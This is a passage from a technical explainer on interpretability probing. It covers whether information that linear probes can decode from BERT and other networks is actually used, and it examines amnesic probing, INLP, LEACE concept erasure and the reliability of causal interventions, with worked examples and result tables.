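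Ready-made word vectors don't fully explain this either. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the main comparison with random word vectors throughout. Using the averaged BiLSTM, the probe identified tense 63.07% of the time after past-tense training and 63.75% after unrestricted training. The corresponding figures for subject number were 69.12% and 68.50%. These results are above chance and nearly the same whether or not the property could help with the task, which they call incidental encoding. However, the simple word-based classifier did much better on tense and about as well on subject number, so the probe may have been detecting traces of individual words rather than a representation of tense or number.

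### An artificial language

It is hard to say exactly what a task about real sentences requires, so Ravichander and colleagues also made up an artificial one. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters, each beginning with a or b. The premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, so "b" entails "ba" but not "ab". They then inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter of some strings, following a different rule in each of four datasets, and probed the encoder for whether a string contained a c. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.2%.

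| Dataset | Strings that contain c | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1 |
| Full | Both strings whenever the hypothesis is entailed | 100.0 |

The network solved the inference task perfectly on all four datasets. In the full dataset it could have done so just by looking for c, and there the probe was also perfect. But the probe still scored over 90% in the noise dataset, where c was random noise. This is the clearest evidence that a network can carry information its task does not need, because in the uncorrelated and partial datasets c still reveals the first letter of a string, which the task requires.

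Ravichander and colleagues then tried to make the encoder discard c. They trained it against a second classifier that was trained to detect c, so that the encoder's objective improved when this classifier failed. On the noise dataset, none of the six settings they tried removed c. At one setting, the second classifier was right only 49.4% of the time, but a new probe trained on the same encoder still detected c with 94.5% accuracy.

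### Why the information survives

The first reason is that the input contains the information, and a network's layers rarely destroy any of it completely. Pimentel and colleagues had argued that different sentences almost never produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for GPT-type language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations at the last token is a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them. The first case is impossible because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the small set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't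 move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same activation. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly from GPT-2's activations, by testing candidate tokens one position at a time until the model produced a matching activation, a far more elaborate procedure than a probe. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that there is only one correct answer, and that the difficulty is in computing it efficiently. The theorem explains why tense is still present in the activations, but not why a small probe can read it.

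Experiments on images show that untrained layers can also leave information in a form that is easy to read. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) applied linear probes to the image classifier AlexNet, using pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Before training, probes on the last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training the network to classify one letter reduced the probes' accuracy on the other, but it stayed above chance.

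Training need not remove information the task does not need, because it changes the weights only where a change would reduce the network's errors. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one that determines the answer and one that records the tense, and the output layer multiplies them by 1 and 0. The second number has no effect on the output, so removing it would not reduce the errors, and a probe that multiplies the two numbers by 0 and 1 reads the tense perfectly. If the layer had only one number, there would be no room for both. Consistent with this, when Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the encoder from 10 to 600 units in the artificial language experiment, it remained about equally good at inference, but c was harder to decode from the smaller encoders.

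The unneeded information that survives in a network may be a very small part of the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined two speech models, one trained to identify speakers and one to transcribe speech. Probes could identify speech sounds from the top layers of the speaker model and speakers from the top layers of the transcription model. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct each model's activations from such features, the information its task did not need contributed almost nothing.

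Training sometimes removes information that the task does not need. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to look at a board of red and green squares and choose the left or right target, whichever matched the more common colour. The targets swapped colours at random. The network had to work out the more common colour to choose a side, but then needed only the side. When training started from random weights, a separate network could extract almost no colour information from the trained network's last layer, which had three units. If the network had first learned to report the colour, traces of that information remained.

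Unneeded information can disappear even from a wide last layer. Kleinman and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to tell whether a picture belonged to an even-numbered or odd-numbered class. Information about the individual class built up in its 512-dimensional last layer early in training and disappeared later. Whether unneeded information remains therefore depends on the starting weights and the training as well as on the layer's size.

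### Unused by what, and where?

Defenders of probing can reply that information which looks useless often does have a use, just not the one the analyst had in mind. Tense may not help with inference on past-tense pairs, but it did help to predict which words occur together when GloVe was made. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, make a more general case for language models. A model that learns to predict the next token might be expected to compute only what helps with that token. Rofin and colleagues show that training can shape the activation at one token in three ways:

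- through the prediction of the very next token
- through later predictions, since later positions can read this activation
- through predictions that do not depend on this activation at all, because the model applies the same weights at every position.

They tested this on a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could identify the state of squares that did not affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than the state of squares that did. For the irrelevant squares, the contribution from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two contributions were positive. The model had learned to represent these squares because they mattered for later moves or at other positions.

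Part of speech, by contrast, probably helps directly in predicting the next word. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked the influence of later predictions. The models became much worse at predicting text, but probes for part of speech remained about as accurate.

The reply is right that "unused" means little without a stated task and set of inputs, but a probe's score still isn't evidence that the network uses the information. The random c's in the artificial language were easy to decode even though they helped with none of the inference examples. Knowing that tense was useful for training GloVe also does little to explain how a network performs inference.

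Whether a network uses information can also depend on the layer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had already used its information about phrase boundaries before the layer they tested. Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these parts predicted how people categorised it.

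To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this with models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance measure and the identity of the most recent unclosed bracket. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but preventing the model from attending to the unclosed bracket ruined it. Removing directions and blocking attention are different kinds of intervention, so the contrast is only suggestive.

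*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, probes could easily read the count from the final-layer activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, even though the probes recovered little about the count.

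## How does amnesic probing test whether a model uses what a probe reads?

Amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues, tests whether a network uses a property by measuring how its output changes when it loses access to that property. The method removes whatever a linear probe can read about the property from an activation, then passes the altered activation to the rest of the network. If the network relies on the property, it should do worse at its task. If its output hardly changes, the property probably contributes little.

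Let c be the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that an activation h produces the output c(h). Amnesic probing removes the property Z from h to get h¬Z, then compares c(h¬Z) with c(h). Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, which predicts a word from the activation at that word's position. For the word "ran", they removed the part of speech from the activation and passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer. If BERT was using the part of speech, it should become worse at predicting "ran", and might even predict a noun.

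Elazar and colleagues changed BERT's activations but not its weights, for two reasons. Retraining BERT so that a second classifier could no longer detect the property would have changed the network they wanted to study, and Elazar and Goldberg had found in 2018 that this kind of training does not remove all of the information.

### Removing what a linear probe can read

Their removal method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed it to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors, so that a classifier could not base decisions on them. For a yes-or-no property, the probe has a single direction w. If w has length 1, this formula removes the part of an activation h that lies along it:

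h̃ = h − (w·h)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score w·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves h̃ = (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The activation (0.2, −1.4) has a score of −1, and the formula also turns it into (0.8, −0.6). The two activations had different scores before the projection and are identical after it. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so two of them would still differ in directions other than w. The activations with a score of zero form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. If the probe has several classes, the projection removes the directions of all its weight rows at once.

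One projection is rarely enough. Suppose that the average verb and the average noun differ by (1, 0). After the projection they still differ by (0.64, −0.48), and a new probe can use this difference. INLP therefore repeats the procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project all the activations onto the nullspace of the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
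4. Stop when a new probe cannot beat the majority baseline. Elazar and colleagues stopped once it came within one percentage point.

Applying all the projections is equivalent to multiplying each activation by a single matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the result lies in the nullspace of every probe trained along the way. They also note that, of all projections onto a probe's nullspace, the one used here moves the activation the least.

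Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate GloVe vectors for words with a strong male association from those with a strong female association. After 35 rounds of INLP, it was right only 49.3% of the time. Removing ten learned directions reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", left it at 80.7%.

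However, INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, and a classifier with one hidden layer could still recover gender 85.0% of the time after the full 35 rounds. This matters less at BERT's last layer, because Elazar and colleagues treat the part that follows as a matrix that scores each word by a weighted sum. When they remove a property from an earlier layer, though, the layers after it are nonlinear and may still be able to use what INLP leaves behind.

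### The random-direction control and the restoration test

Removing directions from an activation can damage it regardless of what they represent. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated each test, removing the same number of random directions instead. If this did as much harm as removing the probe's directions, the test gave no evidence that BERT used the property.

INLP may also remove information that correlates with the property. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so a probe for the role may partly rely on position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues added the true label back to each altered activation, as a vector of 32 numbers specific to that label, and retrained the word-prediction layer while keeping the rest of BERT frozen. If the activation had lost only the property, this should restore BERT's performance. They call the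 resulting score "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of that name.

If performance does not return, INLP must have removed something else that word prediction depends on. If it does return, the removal may still have been imprecise, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because the retrained layer may use the label to compensate for other lost information. The label can also add information that the original activations lacked. Adding labels to unaltered activations and retraining raised the word prediction score three to four points above its original level. Full recovery should therefore bring the score somewhat above the original.

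Hewitt and Liang's control task would not work well here. A probe can succeed on it only by identifying words, so removing the probe's directions removes the information BERT needs to name words. When Elazar and colleagues tried it, removing these directions did more damage than removing random ones but less than removing the real properties.

### What happened to BERT's predictions

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to predict 15% of the tokens in its training text. They replaced most of these tokens with a mask marker but left a tenth of them unchanged, so BERT can also predict words that are present in its input. Elazar and colleagues began with unmasked words. They used the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and removed each property from the last layer.

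They tested six properties. The first was the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to its head, such as subject, and has 41 classes. The second and third were fine part-of-speech tags, with 45 classes, and coarse ones, with 12. The fourth was the named-entity label, which marks names of people, places and so on. The last two were whether a phrase starts at the word and whether one ends there. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions, and the last four columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting the word.

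| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Before removal | After removal | After random removal | Restoration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
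| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The results for coarse part of speech are the clearest evidence that BERT uses what the probe reads. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than five. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to 97.26%. Removing fine part of speech lowered accuracy much more, but so did its random control. The difference between the two drops was still 44 points, and restoring the label recovered most of the loss.

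A later replication weakens the result for fine part of speech. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) needed to remove 765 directions to erase fine part of speech with INLP. Removing that many random directions reduced accuracy to 4.86%, lower than the 14.6% left after INLP. They did find an effect when they used newer removal methods that need fewer directions.

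The dependency test is weak evidence about whether BERT uses dependency labels. It removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional activation, and removing random directions did almost as much harm as removing the probe's. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78%, so the removal had also taken out much other information that BERT needed. Elazar and colleagues admit that unrelated features must have been removed too, but they still list dependency information among the properties that matter for word prediction, which their figures hardly support.

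The number of directions removed is slightly higher than the number of dimensions lost. It is the number of classes multiplied by the number of rounds, which for dependency labels is 41 × 18 = 738, but the 41 directions from one round can overlap. In a later test the count reached 820, more than the activation has dimensions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the loss in their replication, where removing 779 directions by this count reduced the number of independent dimensions by 629, still most of the 739 that their activations had before the removal.

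Removing phrase starts, by contrast, raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Accuracy could miss a change in how BERT ranked the other words, so Elazar and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between its predictions before and after the removal. The divergence was 0.01 for phrase boundaries, the same as for random directions. For coarse part of speech, it was 3.21, compared with 0.36 for random directions. BERT's word-prediction layer therefore seems to make almost no use of phrase boundaries, even though a linear probe can read them well above the majority baseline.

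### Is probe accuracy unrelated to use?

Elazar and colleagues conclude more broadly from this table that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance for the task. They report a rank correlation of 0.085 (printed as 8.5) with a p-value of 0.871. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even a strong one could easily go undetected.

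The result also depends heavily on how we analyse the six properties. Dependency labels have the lowest probe accuracy and the largest drop in word prediction, but most of that drop could have come from removing so many directions. If we exclude dependency labels, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop is 0.6. Comparing raw accuracies is also misleading, because the majority baseline ranges from 11% for dependency labels to 86% for named entities. If we rank all six properties by how far the probe beats this baseline, the correlation with the drop is 0.77. Six properties are too few to show whether probe accuracy predicts importance.

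The size of the drop is an uncertain measure of a property's importance, because removing a property with more classes usually removes more directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore decline to rank the properties. One clear example is still enough to show that a property can be easy to decode without being used later, and phrase boundaries are such an example.

Li and colleagues also found, in GPT-2, that probe accuracy was a poor guide to a property's importance. They removed the attention heads that mattered most for each property, rather than projecting out directions. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Removing the heads for named entities harmed next-word prediction the most, but Li and colleagues warn that removing heads may also remove other information.

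*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that make up a probe's direction with those that affect the output of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features most aligned with the probe had only about 12% overlap with those the model relied on, and the rank correlation was 0.10. Removing features important to both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. This is better evidence than six properties can provide, although it compares features within a probe rather than different probes.

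In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested language models at several stages of training by adding a probe's direction instead of removing it. This had no clear effect in 43 of 48 cases, although probes could read the variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested.

### When BERT cannot see the word

When the word BERT has to predict is in its input, BERT can do well mostly by copying it. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the word masked, which is closer to how BERT was trained. BERT then had to predict the word from its context, and its accuracy was 57% to 58% before any information was removed.

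Removing coarse part of speech again lowered accuracy greatly, from 56.98% to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.55%. For dependency labels, the test removed 820 directions and accuracy fell to 4.67%, the same as with random directions, so we can't tell from the final accuracy whether BERT uses dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues also plotted accuracy after each round of INLP, and it fell faster than with random directions. Comparisons after a few rounds are more informative here because the activation still contains most of its information.

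Phrase boundaries now had a small effect even at the last layer. Removing phrase ends reduced accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, about a point more than random removal did. The effect of removing phrase starts was about half as large. So whether BERT's last layer uses phrase boundaries may depend on whether the word being predicted is masked.

With the word masked, the loss of part of speech affected some kinds of words far more than others (accuracy in per cent):

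| Masked word | Before removal | After random removal | After removing coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

We would expect this pattern if BERT uses part of speech to narrow down the candidates for the missing word. English has only a few conjunctions and determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech rules out far more candidates when the missing word is a conjunction or determiner than when it is a noun.

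The mistakes fit this explanation too. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "and", "of" and "a" before the removal and "rotate", "say" and "final" afterwards. They also used an automatic tagger on 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. BERT predicted a noun or a verb at 200 of them before the removal and at 3,982 afterwards. These errors are more convincing evidence than the drop in accuracy alone, because general damage could make BERT less accurate but would not so readily explain why it began to confuse parts of speech.

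Elazar and colleagues also removed one distinction at a time, such as whether a word is a determiner, using 60 rounds of INLP for each. Removing the determiner distinction lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Removing the noun distinction lowered it only to 55.79%, just below the range for removing random directions (56.05% to 56.49%). Whether BERT uses part of speech therefore depends partly on which part of speech is tested.

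A property could matter for a few word predictions without noticeably changing average performance. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) therefore uses a task that requires the property. It applies amnesic probing, using INLP to remove information about whether a word is singular or plural, then tests whether the model can still make verbs agree with their subjects. If the model uses this information, agreement should suffer even if most other predictions do not.

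### Removing a property from earlier layers

In all the tests so far, Elazar and colleagues removed the property after BERT's twelfth layer, when only word prediction remained. A property that BERT had already used in the sixth layer would look unimportant. They suspected that BERT used phrase boundaries before the last layer, and tested this by running INLP on each earlier layer's activations and letting the remaining layers process the result.

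For masked words, removing information about phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and removing information about phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6. This supports the suspicion that BERT uses phrase boundaries in its middle layers, though the losses for phrase starts were small. The support is also indirect, because the finding that phrase boundaries did not matter at the last layer came from unmasked words. A negative result from amnesic probing at one layer means only that the network does not use the property from that layer on.

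Probes and amnesic probing also gave different results about which layers matter for part of speech. For masked words, removing part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the last few layers. For unmasked words, probes could read it with over 80% accuracy from every layer, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11, where the model's accuracy fell by 41 points. Earlier probing research had concluded that BERT processes part of speech in its early layers. Elazar and colleagues note that this research used a larger version of BERT, so the two results are not directly comparable.

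These comparisons assume that a removed property stays removed, but often it did not. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer and then trained new probes on all the later ones. When they removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words unmasked, the later probes were 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After removal from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. With masked words, the pattern was reversed. After part of speech was removed from layer 2, probes on later layers were 33% to 42% accurate, not far above the majority baseline of 32%.

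Later layers could recover a removed property in at least two ways. They could convert the nonlinear traces that INLP leaves in place into a form that a linear probe can read, or they could recompute the property from other information. An unmasked word's activation still reveals much about which word it is, and the word suggests its usual part of speech. For a masked word, the layers can use only the context, which may be why early removal was so much harder to undo for masked words.

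Recovery makes a small effect at an early layer difficult to interpret. BERT may not have relied on part of speech there, or it may have relied on it and quickly restored it after removal. The results for masked words fit the second possibility, since removal did the most harm around layer 3, where the information was also hard to restore. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured similar recovery in merged models, though for a component of the activations produced by merging rather than a linguistic property. After this component was erased at layer 3 or layer 8, later layers rebuilt it almost exactly. After erasure at layer 20, it regained 84% of its original size by the output.

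The problems with amnesic probing therefore depend on depth. Near the output, the network has few layers left in which to restore what INLP removes, but it may already have finished using the property. In earlier layers, the network may still use the property later, but it also has more layers in which to restore it. Barez and colleagues point out that the conclusion at any depth depends on the removal being surgical, and removing 738 directions is not surgical.

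## How reliable are tests that remove or alter what a probe found?

Amnesic probing works only if removing the direction of a probe's weights from an activation also removes the variable the probe predicts. This can fail because the direction that best predicts a variable may differ from the direction in which the network encodes it.

### Weights and encoding directions

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The signal s is 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns. The noise n has mean 0 and variance 1, and is unrelated to part of speech. The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. It weights x₂ as heavily as x₁, although x₂ alone contains no information about part of speech and is useful only for cancelling the noise in x₁.

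A variable's encoding direction is the direction the activation moves, on average, when the variable changes. Verbs and nouns differ by 2 in x₁ and not at all in x₂, so the encoding direction here is (1, 0).

If INLP deletes the direction of the probe's weights, (s + n, n) becomes (n + s/2, n + s/2). Half of the signal remains, and x₂ now contains it too. A new probe can still beat chance, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). This also removes the noise, which the network may have used for something else. Deleting the encoding direction would have removed the signal in one step and left (0, n).

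This problem is well known in brain imaging, where researchers want to interpret a classifier's weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. Their correction, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes it, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data and divides by the variance of the target. In the two-dimensional example, the covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and the target's variance is 1, so the weights (1, −1) become (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), the encoding direction.

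### When the property and the task go together

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that a probe can use the wrong features even when there is no noise to cancel. Suppose that a network stores a person's profession in one number and their gender in another, and that the sign of the second number always gives the gender. A gender probe then needs only the second number. Kumar and colleagues assume a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Here are six biographies:

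| Gender | Profession number | Gender number | Both numbers after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Woman | −1 | 3 | −2, 2 |
| Woman | 1 | 3 | −1, 1 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| Man | 1 | −3 | 2, −2 |
| Man | −1 | −3 | 1, −1 |

A boundary based on the gender number alone lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest biographies. A boundary that weights both numbers equally lies at a distance of 1.41, so the max-margin probe uses profession too, although this makes it no more accurate. The distance increases because the profession and gender numbers have the same sign in the two biographies closest to the first boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin probe uses the task's features whenever those features separate the two classes among the examples nearest to the ideal boundary.

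One round of INLP changes the profession number of the third biography from 1 to −1. A classifier that judged profession by the sign of this number and ignored gender now misclassifies that biography. Gender is still readable in four of the six biographies. A second round would turn every activation into (0, 0).

Their theorem generalises this example. The first round of INLP mixes the task's features with the property's, and later rounds cannot undo the damage. If the probe uses only the task's features, INLP damages those features and leaves the property untouched. Each further round shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

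The proof assumes that the network is frozen and stores the two kinds of features in separate dimensions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained each classifier only on examples where the property had a single value, so the classifier could not learn to rely on it, and removing it should have had no effect.

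INLP nevertheless reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing, except when negation and contradiction were unrelated in the data used for the removal. On two tasks with Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60% when the property and the task label were correlated. An analyst who looked only at the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had used the property. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On artificial data in which the property was sentence length, one classifier came to depend more on length. At the point where its accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

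Some damage to the task's features is unavoidable if the task label and the property are correlated and the analyst requires that no probe beat the majority baseline. Suppose each label is positive half the time and the two agree in 80% of examples. A probe can then identify the property 80% of the time from the task's features alone, compared with a baseline of 50%, so INLP will keep removing directions until it has removed those features too.

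Removing part of speech from BERT's representations may also remove information about the word itself, because the two are strongly correlated. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, since random directions carry no special information about the correlated features. Kumar and colleagues describe amnesic probing as relying only on the drop in accuracy, but Elazar and colleagues also ran a restoration test. BERT's full recovery in that test for coarse part of speech is a partial defence against the objection.

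### Erasing linear information with the smallest change

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which uses the average activation of each class instead of a probe's weights. The method relies on a theorem that a linear probe can learn nothing useful about the class from the activations if and only if every class has the same average activation.

If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as the −log P loss usually used to train probes, because replacing every activation with the average for its class never raises a linear probe's average loss. When those averages are equal, the replacement gives the probe the same input every time, so a probe that ignores its input could do just as well.

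LEACE makes the averages equal with this formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference between the two class averages. In the example with s and n, it uses the probe's weights to compute x₁ − x₂ = s, then subtracts s along the encoding direction, which changes only x₁ and leaves (n, n).

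This changes the activation by s, an average squared change of 1. Deleting the encoding direction outright changes it by s + n, an average squared change of 2. The LEACE paper proves that no other method combining a linear map with a constant shift can erase the same information with a smaller change.

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" repeated Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still beat the majority baseline. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The methods also disagreed about where part of speech matters: INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed so much other information, and because it matches Elazar and colleagues' finding for unmasked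 words.

Correlated features are a problem for LEACE too. If gender and profession are correlated, making the average activations for women and men equal also removes some information about profession. This loss may be small in practice. On a set of short biographies, LEACE reduced a gender probe's accuracy to chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

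### What LEACE leaves behind

Classes with the same average can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after erasure, one number in the activation is always 0 for nouns, while for verbs it is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a probe with a hidden layer can separate the classes perfectly by checking whether the number differs from 0, and the network's later layers could do the same.

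Even a linear score can still be informative. In this example, a random verb scores higher than a random noun 75% of the time, an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages do not guarantee a chance-level AUROC. If nouns and verbs are equally common, a threshold of 0.5 would classify 87.5% of the words correctly. LEACE's guarantee covers linear probes trained with convex losses, but not every possible threshold.

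The LEACE paper compared how often a classifier correctly identified profession from the biographies of women and men in the same profession. Erasing gender information reduced the gap between them from 0.198 to 0.084, but training a new classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. One possible reason is that LEACE equalises the average activations for women and men overall but not within each profession.

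The LEACE paper conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is impossible unless you know in detail how the data was generated. Earlier attempts to block one family of nonlinear probes did not work well against other families.

### How complete and how clean are the edits?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used verb agreement in BERT to test methods that remove a property and methods that switch it to its opposite. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The nearby plural noun, "keys", should make no difference. Canby and colleagues edited the subject's number in the activation at the blank and checked whether this left the nearby noun's number unchanged.

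To check their edits, they trained separate "validation" probes on different sentences, selected so that the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. These probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the nearby noun's with 88.4%. Canby and colleagues then computed two scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the subject is to the intended result. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 80%, completeness is 0.8. If the edit should remove the number altogether, the intended result is 50%, and a probability of 80% gives a completeness of only 0.4.
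- Preservation measures how little the output for the nearby noun changes. Canby and colleagues call this "selectivity", but it is not Hewitt and Liang's measure.

They combine the two into a reliability score, the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. INLP and another method, RLACE, remove linear information. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack adjust the activation within fixed limits until a nonlinear probe gives the opposite answer. At BERT's last layer, each method's most reliable setting scored as follows:

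| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switch, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switch, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method scored well on everything. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits tended to change BERT's behaviour more. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before editing, but almost always chose the wrong one after AlterRep edits with most settings.

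The removal methods may score low on completeness partly because of how Canby and colleagues measured it. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation without grammatical number and might not output 50% for one. Canby and colleagues accept this explanation but consider it a problem with removal itself, because no sentence corresponds to the activation that removal is supposed to produce. BERT's later layers have never processed such an activation either.

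The high scores for switching also call for caution, because a strong enough push in the right direction can produce a high-confidence probe prediction even if the activation no longer resembles anything BERT produces. Preservation covers only one other property, so it would not detect the removal of anything else. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that more powerful edits may do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to say why the model's behaviour changed.

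These results come from one task and an old model, but the same scores are now used on newer models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies them to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M and reports perfect completeness for its new method.

### Later layers can restore the information

The validation probes check the activation immediately after the edit. Later layers may still restore the property, as they did when Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from BERT's early layers. If the network holds two copies of the property, an analyst who removes each one separately might see no change and conclude that the network uses neither.

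Concept scrubbing, introduced with LEACE, is meant to prevent this by erasing the property at every layer. Because each erasure changes the activations of all later layers, the method erases the property at the first layer, computes the second layer's activations from the result, fits the next erasure to those, and continues to the last layer. INLP cannot be used this way because its side effects would reduce the model's output to gibberish.

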